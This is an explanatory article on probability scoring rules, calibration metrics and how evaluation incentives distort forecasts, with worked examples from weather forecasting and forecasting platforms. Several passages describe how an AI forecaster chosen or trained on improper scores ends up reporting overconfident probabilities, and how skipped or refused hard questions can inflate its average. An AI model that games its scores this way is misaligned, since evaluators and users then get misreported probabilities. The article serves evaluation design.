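# How scoring targets distort the probability forecasts of AI systems

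## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and targets

A probability forecast gives the chance of an uncertain event as a number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower will default. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and AI systems now produce them too. A language model might estimate the chance that a bill will pass, or a classifier the chance that a scan shows a tumour. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since a dry day is compatible with a 70% chance of rain. People who compare forecasters therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and average that number over many events.

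Employers use scores to set pay, contests use them to rank entrants, and developers use them to choose between models, so forecasters have reason to ask which forecast will score best. A forecaster's *belief* is the probability it actually holds or, for a machine that may not hold beliefs, the probability that its information supports. Its *report* is the probability it submits. The *best report* is the one that maximises the forecaster's expected reward, given its belief. An evaluation encourages honest forecasts only if the best report is the same as the belief.

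In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system". They chose forecasts according to how they would score, because working that out is often easier than predicting the weather. Brier wanted a verification scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He thought this was difficult and perhaps impossible in general, but believed he had found a way to do it for probability forecasts.

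### Scores that reward an honest report

For a yes/no event, the Brier score in its usual modern form is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better and zero is perfect. (Brier himself added up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

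Write p for the belief and r for the report. By the forecaster's own lights, the event happens with probability p and costs it (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p and costs it r². So:

expected score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot control p(1 − p). The other term is zero when r equals p and positive everywhere else, so only the honest report gives the lowest expected score. A forecaster that believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.22 if it reports 80%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Brier remarked that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

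Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Plain accuracy, which gives one point whenever the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects 0.7 points from any report above 50%, including 51% and 99%.

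The other standard strictly proper rule is the log score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected score is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. With natural logarithms and a belief of 70%, the honest report has an expected score of −0.61, and a report of 90% has an expected score of −0.76. A report of 100% has an expected score of minus infinity, because the forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of an outcome to which it gave zero probability.

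According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scoring rules had become a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology by the 1970s. Infinitely many such rules exist, because every strictly convex function on the probabilities generates one, and they differ in which errors they penalize most.

Not every sensible-looking formula belongs to the family. Absolute error, the plain distance between report and outcome, seems at least as natural as its square. Its expected value is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which rearranges to p − (2p − 1)r. As a function of r this is a straight line, so the lowest point lies at one end of the scale and not at the belief. With a belief of 70%:

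- reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42
- reporting 100% gives an expected error of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

When a forecast is scored by its absolute error, the best report is 100% for any belief above 50%, whether 51% or 99%, and 0% for any belief below 50%. A forecaster that optimizes its score therefore reports only which side of 50% its belief is on. Gneiting and Raftery find the same defect in the linear score, which equals the probability (or, for a quantity such as temperature, the probability density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes/no event, the linear score is one minus the absolute error.

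### Calibration, and what it leaves out

An average score combines two qualities that an evaluator may want to measure separately. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Dawid's example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which it assigned a probability of 30% occur. Brier's paper includes an early calibration check of 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent after the higher forecasts, but it apparently followed only about half of those between 80% and 100%. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

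The other quality is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who reports 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. A second forecaster reports 10% on 150 of the days, and it rains on 15 of them. On the other 50 days she reports 90%, and it rains on 45. She is also perfectly calibrated, and far more useful. A third forecaster picks out the same 50 days but is overconfident, reporting 100% on those days and 0% on the rest.

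The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take the Brier score apart so that these differences become visible. In the notation that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each reported probability and how often the event occurred when that probability was reported. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the event's overall frequency, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it does not depend on the forecasts.

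| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 90% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Siegert also gives a derivation that explains why the split works. Replacing each of the third forecaster's reports with the frequency that followed it changes 0% to 10% and 100% to 90%. This improves the score from 0.10 to 0.09, and the improvement of 0.01 is the reliability term. A constant report of 30% scores 0.21, which is the uncertainty term. The corrected forecasts score 0.12 better than the constant report, and that difference is the resolution term.

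The derivation also suggests that poor resolution is a worse failing than poor reliability. Relabelling turns the third forecaster into the second, but it cannot help the first, whose reports never vary. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that an evaluator can correct reliability statistically after the fact, but not resolution. The correction requires enough past forecasts to estimate the frequencies. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives reliability and resolution terms for proper scores in general, not just the Brier score. Murphy's formula assumes a limited set of distinct reports. Siegert notes that if forecasters use the whole scale and the evaluator groups their reports into bins, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

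### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers usually measure calibration on its own, with the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes it as the most common calibration metric in the field and credits it to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. In principle, ECE is the average absolute gap between a report and the frequency of the event among all cases that received that report. In practice few cases share exactly the same report, so the evaluator sorts them into bins, compares the average report in each bin with the observed frequency there, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the forecasts. Here is the calculation for 100 made-up forecasts:

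| Bin | Forecasts | Average report | Events | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–33% | 50 | 10% | 6 | 12% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 34–66% | 30 | 50% | 12 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 67–100% | 20 | 90% | 14 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08.

The choice of bins can hide errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors inside one bin can cancel. Suppose the 30 forecasts in the middle bin were fifteen reports of 40% and fifteen of 60%, and all twelve events followed the reports of 40%. The true frequencies are then 80% and 0%, so the reports are off by 40 and 60 points, but the bin shows a gap of only 10 points because its average forecast is 50% and its overall frequency is 40%.

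Readers of AI papers also need to check which probability went into the bins, because the choice can change the calibration results for the same model. For a forecast of a yes/no event, it is the probability of "yes", anywhere from 0 to 100%. Many classification papers instead use the model's "confidence", the probability of the answer it ranks first, and compare that with how often that answer is correct. With two possible answers, the confidence can never fall below 50%, so half of the scale stays empty, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) observes.

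ECE is calculated over a whole set of forecasts and does not score individual ones, so it is not a scoring rule and the three-line proof above does not apply to it. The forecaster who says 30% every day already has an ECE of zero.

### When the metric becomes a target

A metric becomes a target once a reward, a rank, a release decision or a training signal depends on it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it monitors.

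Strictly proper scoring rules are an attempt to build a measure that still works when forecasters optimize for it. A forecaster that optimizes its expected Brier score will report its own belief. But the proof covers only the narrow case where the reward is linear in the score, the forecast does not affect the event, and the forecaster has nothing else at stake.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1971 paper is a founding text of the theory, did not think that real experts meet these conditions. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006) reproduces much of that paper's section on practice. Savage wrote that large payments make an expert think harder but also make the reports reflect the expert's attitude to money. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments would be enough. He also thought that using proper scoring rules on professionals is always complicated by their incentive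 "to appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy" of retention and promotion.

Savage's worry concerns a forecaster that sees how the reward works and adjusts its reports to increase it. There is laboratory evidence that people do this. Nelson and Bessler (1989) selected subjects who valued money linearly over the range of the rewards, then had them make probability forecasts under an improper rule. Over many periods the subjects behaved as the theory predicts, but inexperienced ones could miss the dominant strategy in the early rounds. A short pilot may therefore make an improper rule look harmless.

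A forecaster can game even a strictly proper rule if the evaluator applies it to the wrong kind of forecast. Gneiting and Raftery report a case from a 2005 machine-learning contest, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, which applied the log score to probability densities. A density, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. If the quantity can take only certain values, a forecaster can raise its score by placing narrow spikes of density on those values, without learning anything about which of them will occur.

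A developer can also create pressure by keeping the best-scoring version of a system, even if no version has any aim. If one version reports its honest 70% and another rounds everything to 0 or 100%, a developer who selects on absolute error will keep the one that rounds, and may sincerely regard it as the better forecaster. Savage also considered selection, and his definition of an "expert" for this purpose fits AI well: "a mechanism, possibly with human components, generating numbers". He thought the rough rule of employing the expert whose past opinions would have earned the most has much to recommend it when the record is long, but is "silly" when the record is meagre.

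A small calculation supports his point even for the Brier score. Suppose events are independent and each has a true probability of 70%, and a developer compares a version that always reports 70% with one that always reports 100%. On a single question, the overconfident version scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over ten questions, it scores better only if at least nine of the events happen, which has a probability of about 15%. The Brier score is strictly proper in both cases, but the developer's choice depends more on luck when there are fewer questions.

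Training adjusts a model's parameters to give its forecasts the best average score on past data, a general method that Gneiting and Raftery describe. If the scoring rule is strictly proper and the model can represent the true distribution, the parameters approach their true values as the amount of data grows. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit statistical models, is this method with the log score.

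If the developer uses absolute error instead, training leads to a different forecast. For events that happen 70% of the time, the slope of the expected error is 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4 at every value of the forecast, so each increase reduces the expected error until the forecast reaches 100%. The final forecast is higher than the model's information supports, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone and the model may not contain a 70% estimate that it is hiding. Instructing the model to be truthful would not change the slope.

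## Choosing a scoring rule

Replacing absolute error with a strictly proper scoring rule removes the pull towards 0 and 100%, but the developer still has to choose among infinitely many such rules. A forecaster that cares only about its expected score should report the same probability under all of them. The rules differ in how much a forecaster loses by reporting a different probability. This difference matters when the forecaster can put only limited effort into its forecasts, or has something to gain from misreporting.

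### The charge for a wrong report

Call the *charge* the expected score that a forecaster gives up by reporting r when its belief is p. The expected Brier score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and an honest report leaves only the second term, so the charge is the first:

Brier charge = (r − p)²

Under the log score the honest report has an expected score of p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and any other report has p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). The difference is

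log charge = p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Brier charge depends only on the distance between report and belief, while the log charge also depends on where on the scale they lie:

| Belief | Report | Brier charge | Log charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

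Multiplying a rule by a constant scales all its penalties equally, so the useful comparison is between penalties under the same rule. The Brier score penalizes reporting 60% for an even-odds event over 100 times as heavily as overstating a 0.1% risk tenfold, while the log score penalizes it about three times as heavily. The two rules also differ on which error is worse for the 0.1% event. The penalty for rounding down to zero is about an eightieth of the penalty for rounding up to 1% under the Brier score, but infinitely larger under the log score.

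### The decisions behind each rule

We can interpret the gap between the two columns by considering the people who use the forecasts. Suppose an official must decide whether to close a road because of a flood risk. Closing it needlessly costs c, and leaving it open during a flood costs 1 − c. If the probability of a flood is p, the expected cost is c(1 − p) for closing the road and (1 − c)p for leaving it open. Closing is cheaper exactly when p is above c, so c is the official's decision threshold.

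A wrong report harms this official only if c lies between the belief and the report, because only then does the report lead to the wrong choice. The extra expected cost is the distance between c and p. Other users have other thresholds, and an evaluator can add up the harm to all of them after giving each threshold a weight w(c):

charge = ∫ w(c) × |c − p| dc, over the thresholds between p and r

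Every proper scoring rule has a weight function of this kind, and every non-negative weight function produces a proper rule. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists the weights for the two standard rules, a constant 2 for the Brier score and 1/(c(1 − c)) for the log score. With the Brier weight, the integral is twice the area of a triangle whose base and height are both |r − p|, which gives (r − p)² again. With the log weight, the integral is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

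The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it barely penalizes reporting 1% instead of 0.1%. Only users with thresholds between those two numbers make a different choice, and those thresholds cover just 0.9% of the scale. The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% carries about as much total weight as the range from 24% to 76%.

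Accuracy puts all its weight on a single threshold, 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the general case, in which the single threshold can be anywhere on the scale. Like accuracy, such a rule is proper but not strictly proper. A rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds, however short, carries some weight.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a family of rules in which the designer chooses two parameters, α and β. The weight on each threshold c is c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1). Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor, and letting both approach 0 gives the log score. With both set to ½, the expected penalty is about 0.0005 for reporting a probability of 0.1% as 1%, and about 0.00004 for reporting it as 0%. Making α smaller than β shifts the weight towards low thresholds, which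 suits events where a missed warning does far more harm than a false alarm.

### Zeros, clipping and wrong answers

Under the log score, a single report of 0% on an event that happens makes the average score infinitely bad. Evaluators often avoid this by clipping the reports before scoring, for example by raising any below 1% to 1% and lowering any above 99% to 99%.

Clipping removes all the weight outside the chosen interval. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that a clipped Brier score is still proper but no longer strictly proper, and the same reasoning applies to the log score. With a floor of 1%, a forecaster that believes 0.1% gets the same log score whether it reports 0%, 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%. Without clipping, its expected penalty for reporting 0% would be infinite. A floor of 0.01% restores some of that penalty.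 Reporting 0% then raises the expected penalty by 0.0014 over reporting 0.1%, while reporting 1% raises it by 0.0067. The designer should therefore set the floor below the smallest probability that could change anyone's decision, even if a higher floor would keep extreme penalties out of the average.

Capping the penalty without changing the reports breaks the scoring rule, because a dishonest report can then have a better expected score than an honest one. Suppose the penalty can never exceed the one for giving the outcome a 1% chance. A report of 0% then gets a perfect score if the event doesn't happen and only the capped penalty if it does. A forecaster that believes the chance is 2% expects a score of −0.092 from reporting 0% and −0.098 from reporting 2%. The best report is 0% for every belief below about 2.7%. This mistake is easy to make in code, for example by taking the logarithm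 of the larger of the floor and the probability given to the actual outcome.

Errors in the recorded outcomes cause another problem for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that, with a constant error rate, a forecaster can get a better log score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting the true one. They cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved by an automated search system. Suppose the evaluator records the wrong outcome 2% of the time. An event with a true probability of 0.1% then has a 2.1% chance of being recorded as having happened, so 2.1% is the best report under any strictly proper scoring rule. Reporting 0.1% instead worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.0004 under the Brier score and 0.044 under the log score. The log score is therefore a poor choice for rare events unless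 someone checks the resolutions carefully.

### Where the effort goes

A strictly proper rule gives every forecaster a reason to report what it believes. A forecaster can also work to improve its beliefs, and the choice of rule affects where that work improves its score most. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, of which fifty have even odds and fifty concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the second, or about 0.149 overall.

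One specialist learns to predict the rare events perfectly but learns nothing about the even-odds questions, so her score is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows nothing special about the rare events but lowers his score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. His overall score is (0.0475 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.10, so he ranks well ahead of the first specialist even though she predicts half the questions perfectly.

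Reaching a Brier score of 0.15 on even-odds questions takes real ability. A forecaster could do it by correctly sorting the questions into a group with an 18% chance and a group with an 82% chance. The example also works with a much less skilled forecaster, because perfect foresight about an event with a 1% chance improves the expected Brier score by 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.01 gained per question by correctly sorting even-odds questions into groups with 40% and 60% chances.

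The log score narrows the gap without reversing it. If the second specialist sorts the questions into the 18% and 82% groups, the average log scores are −0.347 for her and −0.335 for him, where higher is better. A designer who wants forecasters to work on rare dangers therefore can't rely on switching to the log score, and may need a rule that puts more weight on low thresholds or a separate score for the rare questions. The choice of rule also affects what a model learns when developers train it on its score, because a model with limited capacity can't reduce every error at once.

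### When the forecaster gains from exaggerating

A forecaster may also have a stake in the number itself. A consultant may attract more clients by making a risk look large, or a developer may want its system to look confident. Suppose the forecaster gains b for each unit by which it raises the report, where one unit is the whole scale from 0 to 100%. Under the Brier score its expected reward is

b × r − (r − p)² − p(1 − p)

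The slope in r is b − 2(r − p), which is zero at r = p + b/2, so the best report is the belief plus b/2, up to a maximum of 100%. Any benefit, however small, shifts the best report, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration and is tiny for small exaggerations. Overstating the belief by one percentage point adds a penalty of only 0.0001, so a benefit of b = 0.02 is enough to make it worthwhile.

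Under the log score, the best report satisfies r − p = b × r(1 − r), so the exaggeration is small near 0% and 100%, where r(1 − r) is small. The following table uses b = 0.3. For a fair comparison, it doubles the Brier score so that its penalties for exaggeration match those of the log score around 50%.

| Belief | Best report, Brier | Best report, doubled Brier | Best report, log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
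| 50% | 65% | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 15.1% | 7.6% | 0.14% |

For even-odds events, the log score and the doubled Brier score resist an outside benefit about equally well, but for rare events the log score is much stronger. With either rule, the evaluator can also reduce exaggeration by multiplying the score. Multiplying the Brier score by k reduces the exaggeration to b/(2k), so when b is 0.3, k must be at least 15 to keep the exaggeration within one percentage point. Savage's warning about large payments applies here, because a forecaster's attitude to money may then distort its reports instead. Bonuses for passing a threshold need a different calculation, because they don't grow at a constant rate as the reported probability rises.

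### The rain forecasts that were too high

A well-known bias in American weather forecasts looks like an example of this. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the channel's forecasts with the rainfall at 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

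If forecasters also cared about their Brier score, a benefit of b = 0.3 would lead them to report 20% when they believed 5%. They would gain 0.045 from the exaggeration and lose 0.0225 in expected score. Exaggerating could benefit them because a viewer who takes 5% to mean a dry day is angry when it rains, but hardly minds having carried an umbrella for nothing. The writer Nate Silver popularized this explanation, and he quotes a Weather Channel meteorologist as saying that the company would be in trouble if its rain forecasts had no bias.

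But a steady benefit of that size would also turn 60% into 75%, and Bickel and Kim found that near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. The benefit would have to exist only at the low end. Angry viewers could explain that, but so could other causes. Bickel and Kim point to the software. The company's forecasters edited the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. A program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would agree with the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all such probabilities as nearly equivalent. The company also rounded its probabilities and had rules about which ones could go with which descriptions.

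The same-day comparison may also overstate the bias. The forecasts covered a 12-hour day, but Bickel and Kim collected them after part of that day had passed in some time zones and counted only the rain that fell afterwards. Next-day forecasts avoid this problem and are still biased, but less so. In *What's the chance of rain?*, a conversion table for seven central US states based on data from 2008 to 2010, rain followed next-day forecasts of 20% between 10% and 12% of the time.

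Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, used a much larger set of almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. The Weather Channel's average next-day forecast was about three percentage points too high in the cool half of the year and less than one point too high in the warm half. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low on average, so the company did not exaggerate the chance of rain at every range. The government's National Weather Service's forecasts were also too low. Part of the reason may be that its website left out most chances below 20% and the researchers counted a missing number as 0%.

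There is better evidence of deliberate distortion around 50%. Of the 16,815 eight-day forecasts in the first study, 4,082 gave a 60% chance of rain and only 95 gave 50%. Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided 50% because it believed users would see it as an admission of ignorance. In the central states, rain followed the eight-day forecasts of 60% only 34–38% of the time. For the 20% forecasts, calibration data alone can't distinguish the effect of a wish to please viewers from that of an editing program. An evaluator who finds a similar gap in an AI system's forecasts should check the rounding and the software that produces the final number before concluding that the system has responded to an incentive.

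### Matching the rule to the decisions

The Brier score is a sensible default when many people will use the forecasts and their decision thresholds are unknown but spread over the whole scale. The penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed 1, so a wrongly recorded outcome does limited damage. However, the Brier score barely distinguishes a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100. If the forecasts will guide insurance, evacuations or other decisions where that difference matters, the log score is better, provided that the recorded outcomes are reliable and any clipping floor is low enough to preserve the difference.

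A weighted rule makes sense when the evaluator knows roughly which thresholds the users have. In medicine, Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues answer the objection by restricting the Brier or log score to a plausible interval of thresholds. Their example is tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough. Experts disagree about the threshold, but they usually propose one between 1.66% and 3%.

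The study compared four models for predicting this risk, one of which used an internal decision threshold of 2% during training. Over the whole scale, this model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it was the best within the interval from 1.66% to 3%, where its average loss on the restricted log score was 0.0123 against 0.0153, and it also had the best restricted Brier score. The result held under moderate changes to the ends of the interval, but the model fell back to last place as the interval widened towards the full scale.

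A hospital that uses the forecasts only to decide about tamoxifen should prefer the restricted score. But the probabilities from the model that scores best could mislead a doctor making a different decision, and the restricted score would not show this. If a forecaster has access to the interval, the restricted score also gives it no incentive to distinguish a 10% risk from a 60% one.

*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes a smoother alternative for clinical predictions, an uneven weight function that reflects what doctors know about the consequences of errors. The rule stays strictly proper if the function gives some weight to every threshold. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can't easily choose or justify the extra parameters of such functions, whereas they can usually name a lowest and a highest plausible threshold. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary Brier score to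 the restricted one meets both concerns. It keeps most of the weight on the relevant decisions and makes the total strictly proper, because any forecast that differs from the system's belief then worsens its expected score.

Few researchers choose a scoring rule deliberately. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, algorithmic fairness and health. At the machine learning and fairness conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes/no classifiers used accuracy, while proper scoring rules such as the Brier and log scores were rare. Paleka and colleagues recommend that evaluations of AI forecasters report at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. When the Brier and log scores disagree about which of two systems is better, the disagreement probably comes from forecasts near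 0 or 100%, which the evaluator can inspect directly. If a reward depends on the result, the evaluator should still name the deciding rule in advance, so that developers can't pick whichever score favours their system.

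## Question choice, averaging and weighting

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty on a single question, but evaluators judge forecasters on their total score over many questions. Honest reports remain best if the evaluator fixes in advance how much each question counts. The expected total is then a weighted sum of the expected scores on the individual questions, so a forecaster minimizes it by minimizing each expected score separately. This argument fails if forecasters can choose which questions enter their total, or if a question's weight depends on its outcome.

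### Skipping the uncertain questions

*Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) points out that comparing forecasters by Brier score assumes they all answer the same questions. Some questions are harder than others even for someone who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who reports the true probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even-odds event and 0.0099 for an event with a 1% chance. It is therefore much easier to score well on whether a plane will crash than on whether it will arrive late.

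Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out what a forecaster should do if it can choose its questions and wants a low average. Suppose it has averaged A over n questions. If it answers one more, on an event to which it gives a probability of p, its expected average becomes

(nA + p(1 − p)) / (n + 1)

A forecaster's expected Brier score on a question is at least p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of the event. Answering can therefore be expected to lower the forecaster's average score, A, only if p(1 − p) is lower than A. Suppose A is 0.16. The product p(1 − p) equals 0.16 when p is 20% or 80% and is higher in between. To keep its average low, the forecaster should skip every question in that range, even if it knows the probability exactly.

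Some answers would make this forecaster's average worse whatever happened. A report of r scores either r² or (1 − r)², and for reports between 40% and 60% both are above the forecaster's average of 0.16. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, an earlier post that Sempere co-wrote, gave only this narrower range as the one to avoid, which understates how many questions are worth skipping.

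As the average improves, the range of probabilities to skip gets wider. At an average of 0.09, it runs from 10% to 90%. A forecaster that can choose its questions freely from the start gets its lowest expected average by answering only the one it is surest about. Its reports are all honest, but nobody gets a forecast for the uncertain questions, which may be the ones people most need help with.

An AI system effectively skips a question when it refuses to answer, runs out of time or returns text from which the evaluator's software can't extract a number. If the evaluator drops these cases, a version that fails on hard questions will have a better average score than one that answers them, and a developer who chooses versions by their average score will keep it.

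The simplest repair is to make every question compulsory. The evaluator can get the same effect by filling in a fixed forecast, c, wherever an answer is missing. If the forecaster's own probability is p, answering with p improves its expected score, calculated from that probability, by (p − c)², so skipping never helps. Filling in 50% gives each missing answer a score of 0.25.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in the crowd's median instead when someone hasn't forecast. This also penalizes people who see that the crowd is wrong and don't correct it, but it gives no special reward to whoever forecasts first. It is less suitable for testing AI systems, because a system that never answered would get the crowd's score.

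Another approach is to compare each forecaster's score with the score it should have expected given its own reports, so that hard questions come with a lower standard. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* explains why this fails: any such comparison is improper. A report of r implies an expected Brier score of r(1 − r). If the forecaster really believes p, the expected difference between its actual score and this standard is

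(r − p)² + p(1 − p) − r(1 − r) = 2r² − (2p + 1)r + p

The lowest point is at r = (p + 0.5)/2, halfway between the belief and 50%. A forecaster that believes the probability is 10% should therefore report 30%. Its expected Brier score is then 0.13, against a standard of 0.21, so it appears to have done better than it should have expected.

### Scores relative to a crowd

A more common way to allow for difficulty is to subtract the crowd's score on the same question. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ranks its users on a "relative Brier score" of this kind, where a negative number means the user beat the crowd. Users cannot change the crowd's score by reporting a different probability, at least if the crowd is large, so an honest report is still best on any question they answer. If a user believes the probability is p and the crowd's forecast is c, the user expects to beat the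 crowd by (p − c)².

If the site averages these differences over the questions that the user chose to answer, she can improve her average by skipping some questions. A user whose average is −0.04 gains only from questions where (p − c)² exceeds 0.04, so she should skip any question on which she is within 20 percentage points of the crowd.

Sempere and Lawsen describe a crowd forecast of 5% for an event that a forecaster knows won't happen. Reporting 0% beats the crowd by 0.0025, or by 0.005 on GJ Open's doubled version of the Brier score. They note that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by an average of 0.05 or more, so correcting the crowd on this question would worsen her average.

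Adding up the differences solves this problem, because any improvement on the crowd then improves the total. But a sum also rewards people for answering many questions, and it can reward them for copying. Suppose the site subtracts the average of the individual users' scores, and two users have reported 20% and 60%. A third knows nothing about the question and copies their mean, 40%:

| Outcome | Average score of the two users | Copier's score | Difference |
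| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event happens | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Event does not happen | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

Sempere and Lawsen prove that under such a rule, a forecaster who copies the crowd's mean forecast never does worse than one who skips the question. The gain equals the variance of the crowd's forecasts, which is 0.04 in this example whichever way the question resolves.

GJ Open's current rule closes most of this loophole. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, GJ Open subtracts the median of users' scores from each user's score. On a yes/no question, the median forecast gets the median score, so copying that forecast gains nothing. But the median covers all current forecasts, however old, while the graph shown to users gives the mean of the most recent 40%. A user who copies the graph tends to gain when the newer forecasts are better informed than the older ones.

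Copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to react to news, because people who copy to collect points rarely update afterwards. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom was then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a new user could reach the site's top 100 within a few months by just copying the community median. They also found that at least one of the top ten did worse per question than the community. They didn't consider copying a serious problem, because newcomers who slightly adjust the crowd's forecast may improve it and learn from the practice.

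A score relative to the crowd also gives forecasters a reason to keep the crowd's forecasts inaccurate. A forecaster could open extra accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, or she could keep her evidence to herself. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. These rates alone are weak evidence of withholding, since busy forecasters may have little time to write, but one of the top ten told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less after realizing that it was better not to share.

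An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by requiring answers to every question and adding up the differences between each entrant's scores and those of a reference forecast that the entrants don't control. To measure independent skill, the evaluator should also collect the answers before showing anyone the crowd's forecast. If forecasters are supposed to cooperate, the evaluator can score them as a group. Sempere and Lawsen also propose rewarding each forecaster partly for the accuracy of the aggregate, but the incentive to share disappears if the resulting scores only determine how a fixed prize is divided.

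### Questions that close early

Other evaluations give a question more weight after one outcome than after the other. Let the weight be w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. The expected weighted Brier score is

p × w₁ × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × w₀ × r²

Setting its slope to zero gives the best report:

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × w₁/w₀

The best report therefore multiplies the honest odds by the ratio of the two weights. The log score leads to the same formula, so changing the scoring rule doesn't help.

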